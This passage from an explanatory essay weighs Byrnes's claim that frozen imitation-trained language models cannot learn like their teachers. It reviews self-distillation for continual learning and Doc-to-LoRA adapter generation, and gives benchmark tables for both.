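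A different architecture might escape the limit. A recurrent network passes a state from each step to the next, and a state of a billion numbers could hold all the weights of another network, which the recurrent network would update at each step. Byrnes accepts that such a network could exist, but he expects that training would never produce it and that it would run many orders of magnitude more slowly than the learner it imitates. He also doubts that Algorithm Distillation disproves his view, because its students may have learned the answers instead of the learning method. The cut-off test from the previous section would help to determine which they learned.

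Another reply is that much useful work needs only short spans of learning. AI research, for instance, already has well-developed concepts and many easy improvements left to make. Byrnes doesn't dispute that models can do a great deal this way. He thinks someone who had read two billion lines of code wouldn't need to learn anything new to complete programming tasks that normally take eight hours. His claim is therefore hard to test with ordinary work, because he can attribute a model's success to what it already knew.

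### Students that keep training

A developer can avoid the limit by continuing to change the weights, but must then keep new training from damaging old abilities. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this problem shrinks as models grow. Language models already go through several very different stages of training, which would not work if each stage erased the one before. Their greater weakness is building on what they have learned. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models do not learn a new field as efficiently as their vast training would suggest.

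*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* applies the on-policy self-distillation described earlier, giving the teacher an expert's demonstration as extra information. On a tool-use test, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the tasks without demonstrations and all of them with demonstrations. In one experiment, the student learned in turn to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medical cases, and kept its earlier skills. A student trained by SFT got worse at each skill once training moved on to the next.

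The method can also add new facts. The student in the next table studied Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its original training data ended. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, tested knowledge of these disasters without mentioning them.

| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training, right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |
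| Training to predict the text of the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

The self-distilled student did almost as well from memory as a model that was given the right article. But earthquakes and floods are familiar concepts, so the test is weak evidence about whether a model could learn a whole new field. The student also didn't learn from the results of its own actions, because all the new information came from demonstrations and articles that the developers supplied. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, does train its model on such results, using RL on real coding sessions, and has updated it as often as every five hours.

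Self-distillation also depends on how well the model learns from its prompt, which is a drawback for small distilled students. On the science questions, a model with 3 billion parameters scored lower with self-distillation than with SFT, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 4 and 7 points higher. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It had trouble making large changes to how a model writes, such as teaching it to reason at length.

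### Predicting the weight changes

Gradient descent is too slow for a model that has to learn in the middle of a conversation. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to read a document and produce the weight changes directly. These changes take the form of a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a much larger weight matrix. During training, the model with the adapter didn't see the document, and learned to give the same answers as the original model, which did.

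The table compares this with ordinary distillation, which runs gradient descent separately for each document. The scores come from a test with long documents and are relative to the score of a model that can read the document while answering.

| Method | Relative score | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90% | 40 seconds |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 75% | 465 seconds |
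| Doc-to-LoRA | 86% | 0.2 seconds |

Ordinary distillation would probably overtake Doc-to-LoRA if it used hundreds or thousands of generated questions, but it would take much longer. In another test, Doc-to-LoRA was trained on texts of at most 256 tokens but could store a four-digit number hidden in a text of 40,000 tokens, five times the underlying model's context window.

These results count against one of Byrnes's broader claims, that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will learn over millions of steps is to run it. Here a network trained by imitation predicted the useful result of several minutes of gradient descent in a fraction of a second. But learning the contents of one document is a much smaller task than inventing a field, and Charakorn and colleagues mostly tested recall and question answering.

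Later work has extended the approach but has done little to change this. *Internalizer* (2026) generates adapters for a 284-billion-parameter model. With an adapter, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of tokens in documents it had not seen before, about 22 percentage points more than without one. *vSFT* (2026) comes closer to learning from experience, because it generates new adapters for an agent each time a supervisor comments on the agent's work.

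### The update rule or the imitation?

Byrnes does not count generated adapters as real continual learning. He would count a system that keeps distilling its own discoveries into its weights, although he doubts that a group of language models could keep inventing useful concepts this way without outside help. His main point is that if a developer repeatedly collects a model's experience and runs gradient descent on it, the model learns because of that loop, not because it once copied a learner.

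Byrnes's claim is about frozen students, so it is fair not to treat systems that keep updating their weights as counterexamples. But in self-distillation the update rule is itself a form of imitation, because the student copies a better-informed version of itself. Imitation could also help choose an update rule. A developer could write down a family of learning procedures that change their own weights, then search for the one that behaves most like a given teacher. Byrnes agrees that this could work in principle.

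The performance of today's leading language models doesn't show whether imitation alone is enough. Their developers also train them by RL, so if a model discovered something new, the RL could be responsible. If it failed to learn from a long context, a frozen model trained in any other way might have failed too. Byrnes believes that most of these models' ability comes from imitation, but he holds this view less firmly than his main argument, which doesn't depend on it.
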